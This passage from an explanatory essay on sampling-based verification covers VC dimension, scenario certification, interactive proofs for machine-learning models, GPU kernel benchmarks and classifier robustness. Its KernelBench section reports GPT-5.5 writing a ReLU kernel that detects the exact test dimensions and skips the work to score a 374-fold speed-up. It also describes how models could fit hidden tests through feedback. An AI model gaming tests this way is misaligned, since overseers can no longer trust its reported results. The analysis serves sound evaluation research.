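If H is infinite, ln|H| is infinite and the formula is useless. But many designs behave identically on the sample, so we can count the different patterns of passes and failures they can produce instead of counting the designs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how varied these patterns can be. It is the size of the largest set of disturbances on which the designs in H can produce every possible pattern. For flood walls it is 1, because a wall that holds back the higher of two floods also holds back the lower one.

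If the designs have VC dimension v, they can produce at most (en/v)^v pass/fail patterns on n ≥ v disturbances, instead of all 2^n. A sample size on the order of (v·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε is then enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every design with V > ε fails on at least one sampled disturbance. Geometers call such a sample an epsilon-net.

In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use both the VC and scenario methods to certify systems whose equations are unknown. They look for a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that is negative outside the safe region and at least zero inside it. After one step, the function's value must be at least a fixed positive fraction of its current value, so a system that starts inside the safe region stays inside. The VC method allows more kinds of function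 but typically needs more samples than the scenario method, which requires the condition to be convex in the function's unknown parameters.

With confidence 1 − δ, both methods guarantee only that at least a 1 − α₁ share of states has a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of staying safe for one more step. Wu and colleagues derive this from Markov's inequality. If a random state and disturbance cause a failure with probability at most α₁α₂, then at most an α₁ share of states can fail with probability above α₂. Setting α₁ and α₂ to 1% each therefore means sampling with ε = 0.0001. With d = 10 and β = 10^(−6), the simple formula then gives about 476,000 samples. Wu and colleagues say that even then, the guarantee doesn't cover every trajectory.

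### Memorised samples, repeated weather and opponents

Without convexity, a single parameter can memorise the sample. Suppose a controller reads the digits of θ as a list of disturbances and acts correctly only on those. The optimiser can write all N scenarios into θ, so that the controller handles all of them but fails on almost all other disturbances. Every scenario is a support constraint, since deleting it would shorten the list. Although d = 1, the VC dimension is infinite, and no number of scenarios gives a guarantee. If θ has a fixed number of digits, H is finite and the union bound applies again, but it requires more scenarios than θ can store.

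Dependent draws cause a problem similar to the one with sorting tests built from templates. Suppose the engineer takes 4,764 days of weather, about 13 years, from the records. In the extreme case where the same weather repeats for ten days at a time, these days provide only about 476 independent scenarios. The binomial sum for d = 10 and ε = 0.01 is then about 0.98, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

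The theorem allows an opponent to choose D, as long as the opponent fixes D before seeing θ and the engineer samples from D. As with the sorting function, the theorem gives no protection against an opponent who sees the design first.

Optimisation makes it easier for such an opponent to find a disturbance that breaks the design. The cheapest plan lets the greenhouse fall to exactly 5 °C in its support scenarios, which leaves no margin. A saboteur who knows those scenarios only has to wait for a night with that weather and open a vent slightly. The engineer can add a margin by designing for 7 °C, but the sample gives no information about how far a saboteur will open the vent.

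### A simulated airliner with 50 scenarios

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) applies the approach to simulations of a Boeing 747 and a pair of water tanks. The controller predicts from recorded data instead of equations and replans at every time step. Its scenarios are its past prediction errors, which it adds to the new forecast. The plan must keep quantities such as the climb rate within limits for every sampled error.

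The plan for the aircraft has 961 free parameters, because it combines 961 stretches of recorded data. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10^(−6), the simple formula requires 19,497 scenarios. The plan for the tanks has 176 parameters and requires 3,797 scenarios. The simulations used 50 scenarios for the aircraft and 20 for the tanks.

Over 200 time steps at the edge of the permitted range, the standard controller broke the aircraft's limits 82 times, and the version with 50 scenarios never did. But the 50-scenario version followed its targets less closely, with the typical error rising from 0.74 to 1.08 feet per second in speed and from 0.35 to 0.80 in climb rate. In the tank test near the limits, violations fell from 397 to 40.

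With 50 scenarios and 961 parameters, the binomial sum equals 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Zieglmeier and colleagues conclude instead that the formula can be overly conservative. The evidence for the controller is the 200-step test run. If the steps were independent, the rule of three would put the violation rate in that one simulated setting below about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

Sampling more scenarios would not fully close the gap. The theorem assumes a cost function fixed before sampling, but this controller's cost function includes the average of the sampled errors, so every scenario can affect the plan. The guarantee also applies to the stored errors, and future errors may differ.

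Zieglmeier and colleagues addressed dependence between the draws by measuring how long prediction errors stayed correlated, and for the tanks they kept only every third error. They also tested an adaptive version that keeps replacing old errors with new ones. This version cut the aircraft's violations from 97 to 11 under changing noise and wind, but they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply because the distribution of errors changes over time.

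### When someone else picks the hypothesis

The convex theorem, as Alamo and colleagues note, covers only the optimal plan, not every plan that passes the sample. An engineer who lets an untrusted contractor do the optimisation must therefore check that the plan is optimal. In many convex problems, the contractor can prove this with a matching lower bound on the objective, which the engineer can check quickly. Buyers of machine-learning models usually have no such proof.

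Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a model on sale for $1 million that is right on 80% of a validation set. The buyer can confirm the 80% on fresh examples, but that doesn't show whether 80% is the best anyone can do or whether a simple alternative could reach 95%.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, formalise this problem as PAC verification. An untrusted prover proposes a hypothesis h, a rule that predicts a label y from an input x. Its loss L(h) is the probability that it gets the label wrong on an example drawn from D. The verifier wants h to be close to the best in a class H:

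*For every h′ in H, L(h) ≤ L(h′) + ε.*

With an honest prover, the verifier must accept such a hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ. With any other prover, however powerful, the probability that the verifier accepts a hypothesis that breaks this condition must be at most δ. Both requirements apply to every distribution D.

If H is known to contain a perfect rule, the verifier only has to test h on fresh examples. The number of examples this takes depends on ε and δ, while the number needed to learn a rule from scratch grows with the VC dimension. Without a perfect rule, the verifier also has to find out how well the other rules in H could do, which is harder. An ordinary cryptographic proof that the seller ran the training as promised doesn't help because the seller may have used skewed data, as Goldwasser and colleagues explain.

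Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, give a general protocol for finite classes in which the verifier supplies the data:

1. The verifier draws a labelled sample S, with a size on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε², where v is the VC dimension of H, and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover returns a hypothesis h, claiming that its error rate on S is within ε/2 of the lowest in H.
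3. The two run an interactive proof about a fixed computation, which tries every member of H on S and compares the best result with that of h.
4. The verifier accepts h only if the proof succeeds.

The sample S is large enough that, with high probability, every member of H has an error rate on S within ε/4 of its true loss. Let g be the member with the lowest true loss. Then L(h) is at most ε/4 above h's error rate on S, which is at most ε/2 above g's error rate on S, which is at most ε/4 above L(g), so L(h) ≤ L(g) + ε. A dishonest prover can succeed only if the sample is unrepresentative or the proof system accepts a false statement, so by the union bound its chance of success is at most the sum of those two probabilities.

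A second version, for cases where every input has one correct label, needs fewer labelled examples. The verifier obtains (8/ε)·ln(2/δ) of them, mixes them with unlabelled ones, and asks the prover to label everything. The prover can't tell which labels the verifier already knows. If more than a fraction ε/8 of the prover's labels are wrong, the verifier catches at least one error with probability at least 1 − δ/2, by the zero-failure bound. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the verifier needs 424 labelled examples, however complicated H is.

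The prover's running time grows with the number of hypotheses in H, so the protocol is impractical for a class of neural networks with billions of parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues found efficient protocols for some particular classes, but they also found a class for which verifying takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

According to Shafer's lecture, the number of random examples a verifier needs grows at least as fast as the square root of v for every class. For one class, a protocol achieves this growth rate. The prover sends a simplified description of D, and the verifier tests whether its own samples fit that description. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification in general is nearly equivalent to a form of this test.

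## GPU kernels accepted after a few random tests

AI-written GPU kernels usually get a much weaker check than PAC verification, where the verifier can draw its own secret examples. The usual check runs the kernel on a handful of random inputs, and the model can often read in its prompt how those inputs are drawn.

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processing unit, a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. Neural networks spend most of their running time in kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication. PyTorch, a popular Python library for building neural networks, has ready-made kernels for these operations, but a specialist can sometimes write a faster one for a particular network. Language models now also write kernels, faster than specialists can check them.

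### How KernelBench accepts a kernel

The best-known test of this skill is KernelBench, a set of 250 problems from Stanford University. Of these, 100 ask for a single operation, 100 for a chain of operations and 50 for a whole network. Each problem gives a reference version in PyTorch, and the model must write a kernel that computes the same thing faster. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a web page by the Stanford group, describes GPU programming as a task with strong verification mechanisms, because running a kernel shows whether it is right. The claim to verify has quantifier depth one:

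*For every input x of the given shape, the kernel's output on x matches the reference, up to rounding.*

KernelBench draws five random inputs of one fixed shape (the dimensions of the input arrays) and accepts the kernel if every output value y′ is close to the reference value y, meaning |y′ − y| ≤ τ + τ|y| for some tolerance τ.

If a kernel passes five random tests, the zero-failure bound rules out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. The tests catch more bugs than this bound suggests, because one input can hold over a billion numbers and an ordinary bug usually gives wrong results for some of them in every test.

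The tolerance τ has to allow for rounding, as in Freivalds' check. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that rounding errors in kernels with large sums can approach 0.0006, so they set τ to 0.001. Tightening τ to 0.0001 lowered the share of single-operation problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved from 99% to 83%, mainly because the check rejected kernels that compute large sums.

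A loose tolerance lets kernels pass without doing any work. KernelBench's current code sets the tolerance, τ, to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that an output of all zeros passes whenever the correct values are smaller than the tolerance, and reports two kernels that passed this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, already knew of this problem in 2025. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* left out tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01.

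### A ReLU that does nothing

One KernelBench problem is to implement ReLU, a common neural-network operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The test input is a table of about 1.6 billion numbers (4,096 by 393,216) drawn uniformly from [0, 1). None of them is negative, so ReLU leaves the table unchanged.

GPT-5.5's kernel checks whether the input has exactly the dimensions used in the test. If it does, the kernel returns the input unchanged; otherwise it computes ReLU correctly. The kernel passed and scored a 374-fold speed-up, the highest in the study. Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate, since the dimensions match the test exactly and the model supplied a working kernel for all others. The model had access to the test dimensions because the standard KernelBench prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs.

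The kernel's failure rate under the test distribution D is exactly zero. A million passed tests would support a PAC guarantee with an ε of three in a million, and the guarantee would be true. But a network using this kernel on a table of that size would get a wrong result nearly every time, because a ReLU's inputs are usually a mix of positive and negative numbers.

If the tester draws the numbers from [−1, 1) instead, a single input exposes the shortcut. For ReLU, the tester could skip random sampling and test every 32-bit number. There are about 4.3 billion of them, which fit in three tables of this size, so three tests cover every case if the kernel treats every position in the table alike.

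A suspiciously fast kernel can be correct. In three of the chain problems, the reference always returns zeros. One of them takes a single number and subtracts its average, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 detected this and wrote kernels that return zeros immediately, for speed-ups of 71x, 34x and 235x. These kernels match the reference on every input, so Zhang and colleagues removed the problems from the benchmark instead of failing the kernels.

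### Hidden tests and a faster baseline

Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models on KernelBench. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, without feedback, and the researchers counted only the fastest correct one. To pass, a kernel had to give correct results on four versions of the test input: the original, and that input multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negated inputs exposed the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut.

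Some of the other failures were ordinary bugs. One GPT-5.5 kernel computes a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the result inaccurate when the two terms are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but it reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large and 0.089 on inputs a hundredth of the size.

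The study also made the PyTorch baseline faster by turning on a setting that lets 32-bit calculations use the special matrix multiplication units in modern Nvidia GPUs, with little loss of accuracy. KernelBench had left this setting off, so a kernel could look fast just by using those units.

With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means that its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. It was still the best of the seven models. The faster baseline accounts for most of the fall:

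| GPT-5.5's average speed-up | Single operations | Chains of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| After the first change | 1.17 (hidden tests) | 0.88 (faster baseline) |
| After both changes | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On a logarithmic scale, the hidden tests account for nearly two-fifths of the fall for single operations but only about a twentieth for chains. Zhang and colleagues don't split the overall fall this way, but they count how many of the 250 problems each change affected. On 53 problems, only the faster baseline mattered, cutting at least one model's speed-up by half or more. On another 29, only the hidden tests mattered, because they rejected at least one model's kernel that had passed the original test. Both mattered on 6 problems and neither on 162.

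The four hidden versions also missed some wrong kernels. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that passed all four and still ran faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four of them to be hacks.

One of the six computes a hinge loss, the average of max(0, 1 − p·t) over a large table of predictions p with targets t. It multiplies each prediction by the target for its row instead of the target for its column. With independent random predictions, the two averages agree to within the tolerance, so the kernel passes all four versions. For a 2 × 2 table with 0s in the first column and 1s in the second, and targets 1 and −1, the right answer is 1.5, but the kernel's method gives 1. This may well be an honest indexing mistake, but the random tests miss it, just as they missed the ReLU shortcut.

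### Stricter checks on accepted kernels

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) ran a wider set of checks on 2,638 kernels from a public collection. The system that produced the collection had apparently accepted all of them. The collection doesn't record correctness, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speed-up as a sign of acceptance.

Some of the checks need no tolerance. For example, repeated runs on one input must give exactly the same output. A total of 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, failed at least one check of this kind.

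Most of these failures come from a single check. Computer arithmetic has special values for infinity and for undefined results such as 0/0 (NaN, or "not a number"). Shah and Shrestha scattered these values through the inputs, and 868 kernels returned an ordinary number where the reference returned NaN or infinity. Without this check, the failure rate falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. Of those, 126 gave different outputs on repeated runs, 62 didn't run at all, 25 reused the same memory for successive outputs and 16 caused a GPU error.

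How much the 39.5% matters therefore depends on whether a kernel has to handle NaN correctly. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have intended to support such inputs, but reply that each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for specific PyTorch code, and that a kernel which hides a NaN can turn a visible training error into silent data corruption. That is a good reason to include NaN in the tests, but the 8.7% is the better figure for someone who only cares about ordinary numbers and wants a result that doesn't depend on the choice of tolerance. In a check that does use tolerances, 23.6% of the kernels it applied to gave wrong values on a wider range of inputs, including very large and very small numbers.

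KernelBench's original check, which used five inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, accepted 1,487 kernels that failed at least one of the stricter checks and rejected only 14 that passed them all. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed kernels by hand. They found 16 broken outright and 8 whose status depended on the tolerance, and dropped the other 7 as out of scope.

The evidence comes mainly from one collection. Excluding failures of numerical precision, 20.2% of 213 kernels from a second source failed, mostly because they didn't work at other shapes. Only one kernel gave wrong values on varied inputs.

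The two studies disagree about whether a kernel should work at other shapes. Shah and Shrestha count failure at other shapes as a violation. Zhang and colleagues keep the shape fixed, because a kernel written for one shape can be much faster. For example, the compiler can produce better code for a loop fixed at 64 iterations. A user who only ever needs one shape loses nothing by using such a kernel. Testing other shapes would not have exposed the ReLU shortcut anyway, because it works correctly at all of them.

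Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested a method that varies the input shape. Across 24 kernels, it caught all 9 that had planted mistakes of the kind language models make and passed all 15 correct ones. One of the mistakes affects softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, and appears only when the list doesn't fill a whole block of memory. None of the ten tests at regular sizes caught it, but six of the ten at deliberately awkward sizes did.

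Because Sarkar planted the faults, the study doesn't measure how often real models make them. Even if the nine were a random sample of real faults, the method could miss up to 28% of them at 95% confidence.

### Fitting the points and fitting the distribution

A kernel can work only on the inputs it was tested on, like a sorting function written only for its 2,995 test lists. Such a kernel fails on nearly all other inputs from the same distribution, so a single fresh input, drawn after the model submits the kernel, will almost certainly expose it. If someone picked the kernel from many candidates because it happened to pass, a larger sample also helps.

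The ReLU shortcut works on every input that D can produce and fails on others. More tests from D therefore don't help, even if they are fresh or secret, so the tester has to change D.

Tests drawn from the new distribution can also miss faulty kernels. Suppose a ReLU kernel finds the first nonzero number in its input, then returns the input unchanged if that number is positive and all zeros if it is negative. This kernel passes all four hidden versions in KernelBench-Verified, because the input table in each version has either no negative numbers or no positive ones. It fails on every table that has both.

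Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their four fixed transformations. They suggest having a language model read each kernel and design inputs to break it. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, adds support for random tests drawn from a wider range of distributions.

Drawing test inputs from a mix of distributions gives a limited guarantee for each one. By the earlier bound for a mild mismatch, a kernel that fails on at most 1% of inputs from an equal mix of four distributions fails on at most 4% of inputs from any one of them. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that none of the four would produce.

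The tester can also hide D from the model. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and generated new kernels, their four confirmed hacks no longer worked. But hiding the dimensions also prevents the model from tailoring its kernel to them, so the kernel loses some legitimate speed.

### Reusing a hidden test

Many systems let a model revise its kernel after seeing the test results. If the tester uses the same hidden sample every time, the model can gradually fit its kernel to that sample. But if the tester reports only pass or fail, we can bound this overfitting.

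Suppose the model's own random choices are fixed in advance. Its first kernel doesn't depend on the hidden sample at all. The second depends only on whether the first one passed, so there are at most two possibilities for it, and at most four for the third. After k answers, the model can produce at most 2^k different outputs, and that list was settled before anyone drew the sample. By the union bound, the chance that any output on the list with a failure rate above ε passes all n tests is at most 2^k·e^(−εn). This is at most δ once

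n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For k = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the required number of tests is (69.3 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 7,230. A kernel submitted once, without feedback, needs 300. The value of k must count every answer from this sample that could have influenced the model, including any that developers used to train it.

Far fewer tests are enough if the model stops at its first pass. Every earlier test result was then a fail, so there is only one possible kernel at each step, and 100 attempts can produce only 100 possible kernels. About 760 tests cover them all. But kernel writers often continue after a pass because they want the fastest correct kernel.

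More detailed feedback requires more tests. If each answer can be one of r messages, r^k replaces 2^k. Reporting which of four distributions the kernel failed on allows 16 messages, which raises the number of tests from 7,230 to about 28,000. Reporting the largest error as a 32-bit number raises it to about 222,000. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that learns which distributions its kernel failed on could adjust the kernel to those distributions without fixing the underlying bug.

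Drawing new inputs for each round is usually better for kernels, since a random-number generator can easily produce them. With 761 fresh tests per round, the chance that any bad kernel passes in 100 rounds is at most 5%. That takes about 76,000 test runs in total, while running the same 7,230 tests in every round takes 723,000. Reuse makes more sense when test inputs are hard to produce, for example when a person has to label each one.

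### Proving that a kernel matches its reference

Formal verification doesn't require choosing D. An equivalence proof shows that the kernel and the PyTorch reference give the same output for every input that meets the stated conditions. The ReLU shortcut can't have such a proof, because a single negative number is a counterexample. Two systems, from October and November 2026, have language models write these proofs and use Lean, a proof-checking program, to verify them, but the systems treat rounding very differently.

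Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) work directly with 32-bit floating-point numbers in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*. They chose 30 KernelBench problems that their translation software could handle, including the ReLU problem, and gave each model up to five valid rounds per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with equivalence proofs for all 30 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 18.

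Those proofs treat the kernel as if its steps ran in sequence. A real kernel runs many threads at once, so a second tool has to prove that the threads don't interfere. Only 22 of Claude's kernels and 11 of GPT's passed both stages. Some failures don't indicate a bug, because a safe kernel can lack the annotations the tool needs for its proof.

Browne and colleagues leave functions such as the exponential undefined in their proofs. They prove that the kernel and the reference apply the same function to the same numbers, and assume that the hardware computes that function identically in both. They also trust their translation of the kernel into Lean and the results of an automatic solver.

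This standard is strict enough that the system rejected one kernel for returning −0 where the reference returned +0, and all five of GPT-5.6 Terra's attempts at softmax for handling NaN differently. Random tests would probably miss both differences. But the order of additions is also part of the specification, so a kernel that sums the same numbers in a different order, as fast parallel kernels often do, doesn't count as equivalent even if the difference is harmless.

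*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by proving equivalence over exact real numbers, where the order of additions doesn't matter. With the language model GLM 5.3, LARK proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels correct in two GPU programming languages and 9 in a third. With Claude Opus 5.5, it proved all 5 kernels in a harder set correct. It also verified 9 of 10 kernels adapted from widely used software. In the tenth, it found a data race, where one thread reads a memory location while another may be writing to it. The race was harmless because the kernel discards the value, but races are generally hard to find with random inputs because their outcome depends on timing.

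LARK proves nothing about rounding or overflow. Over the real numbers, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is exactly the variance, so a LARK proof would not rule out the error of 0.236 in GPT-5.5's kernel. Tests have to cover rounding and overflow, which means choosing a tolerance and a test distribution again.

The guarantee also depends on LARK's model of the GPU and its formal version of the PyTorch reference. A language model writes the formal version, and people can review it in advance. The GPU model has unlimited memory, so a proof doesn't rule out a kernel writing beyond the memory set aside for it. The proofs also take a lot of computation. GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens for each single-operation kernel it verified in PTX, a low-level Nvidia language.

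Even a complete equivalence proof covers only a kernel's output. A kernel that just calls an existing library can be proven equivalent, even if the task was to write a new kernel. *KernelAudit* (2026) argues that a test used to reward kernel-writing models also needs evidence about how the kernel computes its output and how the tester measured its speed.

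## Certifying that an image classifier is robust

An image classifier can label nearly all test photographs correctly and still give a wrong label when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Tests on ordinary photographs rarely contain any, just as the ReLU test inputs contained no negative numbers. An approver who worries about such alterations needs a claim with two universal quantifiers:

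*For every image x and every change u of size less than ρ, the classifier gives x + u the same label as x.*

The two quantifiers, over images and over changes, form a single block instead of alternating as they do in games, so the quantifier depth is still one. A counterexample is one image together with one change. The approver can sample the images, the changes or both, and each choice gives a very different guarantee.

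An image here is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each colour of each pixel. Some researchers measure the size of a change to an image by the largest change to any single number. Others use its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

No useful classifier satisfies the claim for every possible image. Someone can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than ρ, and the label has to change at one of those steps. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts the claim to images whose labels have a confidence score of at least κ. A network usually attaches such a score, between 0 and 1, to the label it chooses.

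### Sampling the images

The approver draws images at random and runs a robustness oracle on each, which returns the distance to the nearest change that alters the label. An image violates the claim if its score is at least κ and the returned distance is below ρ.

If the approver fixes ρ and κ beforehand, the zero-failure bound applies. If about 53,000 sampled images show no violation, the violation rate is at most one in 10,000, with 99.5% confidence. But approvers seldom know in advance which distance a classifier can withstand. Blohm and colleagues want one sample that covers every pair of ρ and κ, so that the approver can use the results to find a safe distance for each score.

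Such a sample has to be an epsilon-net. Given a family of regions, a set of points is an ε-net if it has at least one point in every region whose probability is ε or more. Any region without a sampled point must then have a probability below ε. An independent sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2))·(ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))),

where d is the VC dimension of the family of regions, the measure of variety that came up with controller designs. Since s appears on both sides, Blohm and colleagues solve for it numerically. With d = 2, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, the answer is 989,534 images, about 19 times as many as for a single pair fixed beforehand.

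The size of the images doesn't appear in the formula. The claim depends only on an image's score and its distance to the nearest error, so each image can be treated as a point in a plane. For a given ρ and κ, the violations fill the quadrant where the distance is below ρ and the score is at least κ. Such quadrants can pick out every subset of two suitably placed points. They can't do this for any three points, because a quadrant that contains both the point with the largest distance and the point with the lowest score contains all three. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

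If few images have high scores, the violation rate among them could be large even when the rate among all images is below ε. So Blohm and colleagues also use the sample to check that at least a share p_min of images reach the score κ. The violation rate among those images is then below ε/p_min, which is 1% for ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01.

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 40 networks had between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters, while exact methods for this kind of global claim can handle only a few hundred. In 211 of 230 runs, the distances taken from the sample also held on 10,000 separate test images, within the permitted violation rate. Blohm and colleagues trace most of the other 19 runs to particular splits of the data. Excluding those splits, 5 of 180 runs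 failed, or 2.8%, where the theory allows 1%.

The samples were not fully independent. No data set had a million spare images, so Blohm and colleagues added random noise to held-out ones. CIFAR-10 provides 10,000 of these, so each appears about 99 times. If all the copies of an image behaved alike, the sample would contain only 10,000 independent draws, and the formula would give an upper limit of 72% instead of 1% on the violation rate among high-scoring images. The correct limit is presumably between the two.

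The guarantee is also sensitive to the choice of distribution. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test distribution and the real one assign to any event. Blohm and colleagues prove that the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With their settings, Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes the guarantee useless.

### What answers for the oracle

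Sampling has removed only the first "for every", the one over images. Each answer from the oracle is still a claim about all of the infinitely many possible changes to one image, and somebody has to establish it for each of the 989,534 images.

An exact verifier can certify that a small network is robust. Blohm and colleagues describe how to use one called Marabou, but it was too slow for their main experiments. They instead used two faster substitutes, one that can overstate robustness and one that can understate it.

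The first, auto_LiRPA, computes limits on what each layer of the network can output for any change to the image up to a given size. If the correct label scores highest everywhere within those limits, no such change can alter the classification. The limits are often wider than necessary, so the program may report a smaller safe distance than the true one, but the certificate still covers every change within the reported distance.

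The second substitute is an attack algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image and takes many small steps, each in the direction that most favours a wrong label, until the label changes. Its final distance from the image is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, because a better search might have found a closer one. If PGD replaces the oracle, a sample in which it finds no error within ρ shows only that PGD rarely finds such errors. A larger sample doesn't help, since PGD can miss the same kind of error around every image.

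That risk is real, because many defences looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Blohm and colleagues used only PGD to certify their largest network, which has 9.5 million parameters. The largest network they checked with auto_LiRPA has 1.7 million parameters. Each run on that network took about four hours, even with a looser ε that required only 31,635 images.

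### Sampling the changes as well

The approver can avoid the oracle by drawing the changes at random too. Baluta, Chua and colleagues do this in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with a tool called PROVERO. It checks the adversarial density around an image, which is the share of nearby points the network gets wrong. The tool only has to run the network, so it works for any architecture.

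PROVERO checks whether the density is at most some threshold θ. It must return "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the density is θ or less, and "no" with at least that probability if the density exceeds θ + η. Either answer is acceptable if the density is between the two values. A smaller η requires more samples. Distinguishing a density of 10% from one of 10.1% with 99% confidence by simple averaging takes more than 55 million samples, or over 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for one large network. PROVERO instead uses a series of hypothesis tests that usually need far fewer samples.

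Baluta and colleagues find that the radius at which the density starts to rise correlates strongly with the distances that attacks reach, so this radius can help to compare two networks. They caution that it is not the distance to the nearest error. One classifier may have a tiny pocket of errors beside the image, and another may have none nearby but get most of the surrounding points wrong farther out. The second withstands larger attacks even though it has the higher density.

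Several later tools support claims of the same kind. RoMA, described in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), applies random changes to an image and records the highest score that any wrong label receives each time. If those scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA uses its tail to estimate how often a wrong label would cross a threshold. It can therefore estimate failure rates far below one in the number of samples, but the estimate depends on the tail keeping its assumed shape beyond the data. Levy and Perl report that the estimates came within 1% of exact counts on networks with 300 neurons. They propose using RoMA to certify AI systems by analogy with aircraft, where failures occur at random, and say that it does not address malicious attacks.

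Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, verify YOLO, a family of networks that draw boxes around the objects in a picture. A small change to the picture could make YOLO miss an object. Formal methods are impractical for the network itself, because computing even basic limits on its outputs could take more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. Liu and colleagues instead apply random changes to the picture and record the range of each output. They then stretch those ranges by a single constant until they contain every output from a second random sample. The constant is the design's only parameter, like the height of the flood wall, so the scenario theorem applies. By their formula, about 3,800 draws are enough for the ranges to cover 99% of random changes, with a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. A formal check then tests whether the last stage of YOLO,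 which chooses among overlapping boxes, would keep the object for every output in those ranges.

Liu and colleagues class the epsilon-net method among those that need too much computation for large inputs. Its sample size doesn't grow with the input, but its oracle needs more computation for a larger image. Their own method uses no such oracle, but its guarantee leaves out up to 1% of the changes, which is where an attacker would look.

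### How near a one-in-a-million error lies

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works out how close such errors should be to an image x. The calculation uses μ, the share of noisy copies of x that the classifier gets wrong when independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is added to every number in the image. It assumes that the errors fill the whole region beyond a flat boundary at distance r from x.

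Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. It is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, and a noisy copy is an error if that variable exceeds r. So μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for r gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If the classifier gets one noisy copy in a million wrong, r is 4.75σ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the length of the noise is close to √150,528 σ, or 388σ, on nearly every draw. Someone searching for an error needs a change only about one-eightieth as long as these random ones, nearly all of which do no harm. The shorter change is enough because the searcher puts all of it into one direction, while the random noise is spread over 150,528.

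Limiting the error rate to one in a billion instead of one in a million takes a thousand times as many error-free draws, but the nearest error is then only 26% farther away, at 6.00σ.

Tools that limit the change to each number separately have the same problem. Take a classifier that adds some of the 150,528 numbers, subtracts the rest, and chooses the label from the total. If a tester moves each number up or down by ρ at random, the total typically shifts by 388ρ. Suppose changing the label requires a shift ten times as large. Random changes then alter the label less than once in 10^21 draws, so every sampling tool would approve the classifier. But an attacker who moves each number in the harmful direction can change the label by moving each one only ρ/39.

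The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on several image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The prediction doesn't cover that error because the 0.1% counts only copies labeled as poodles.

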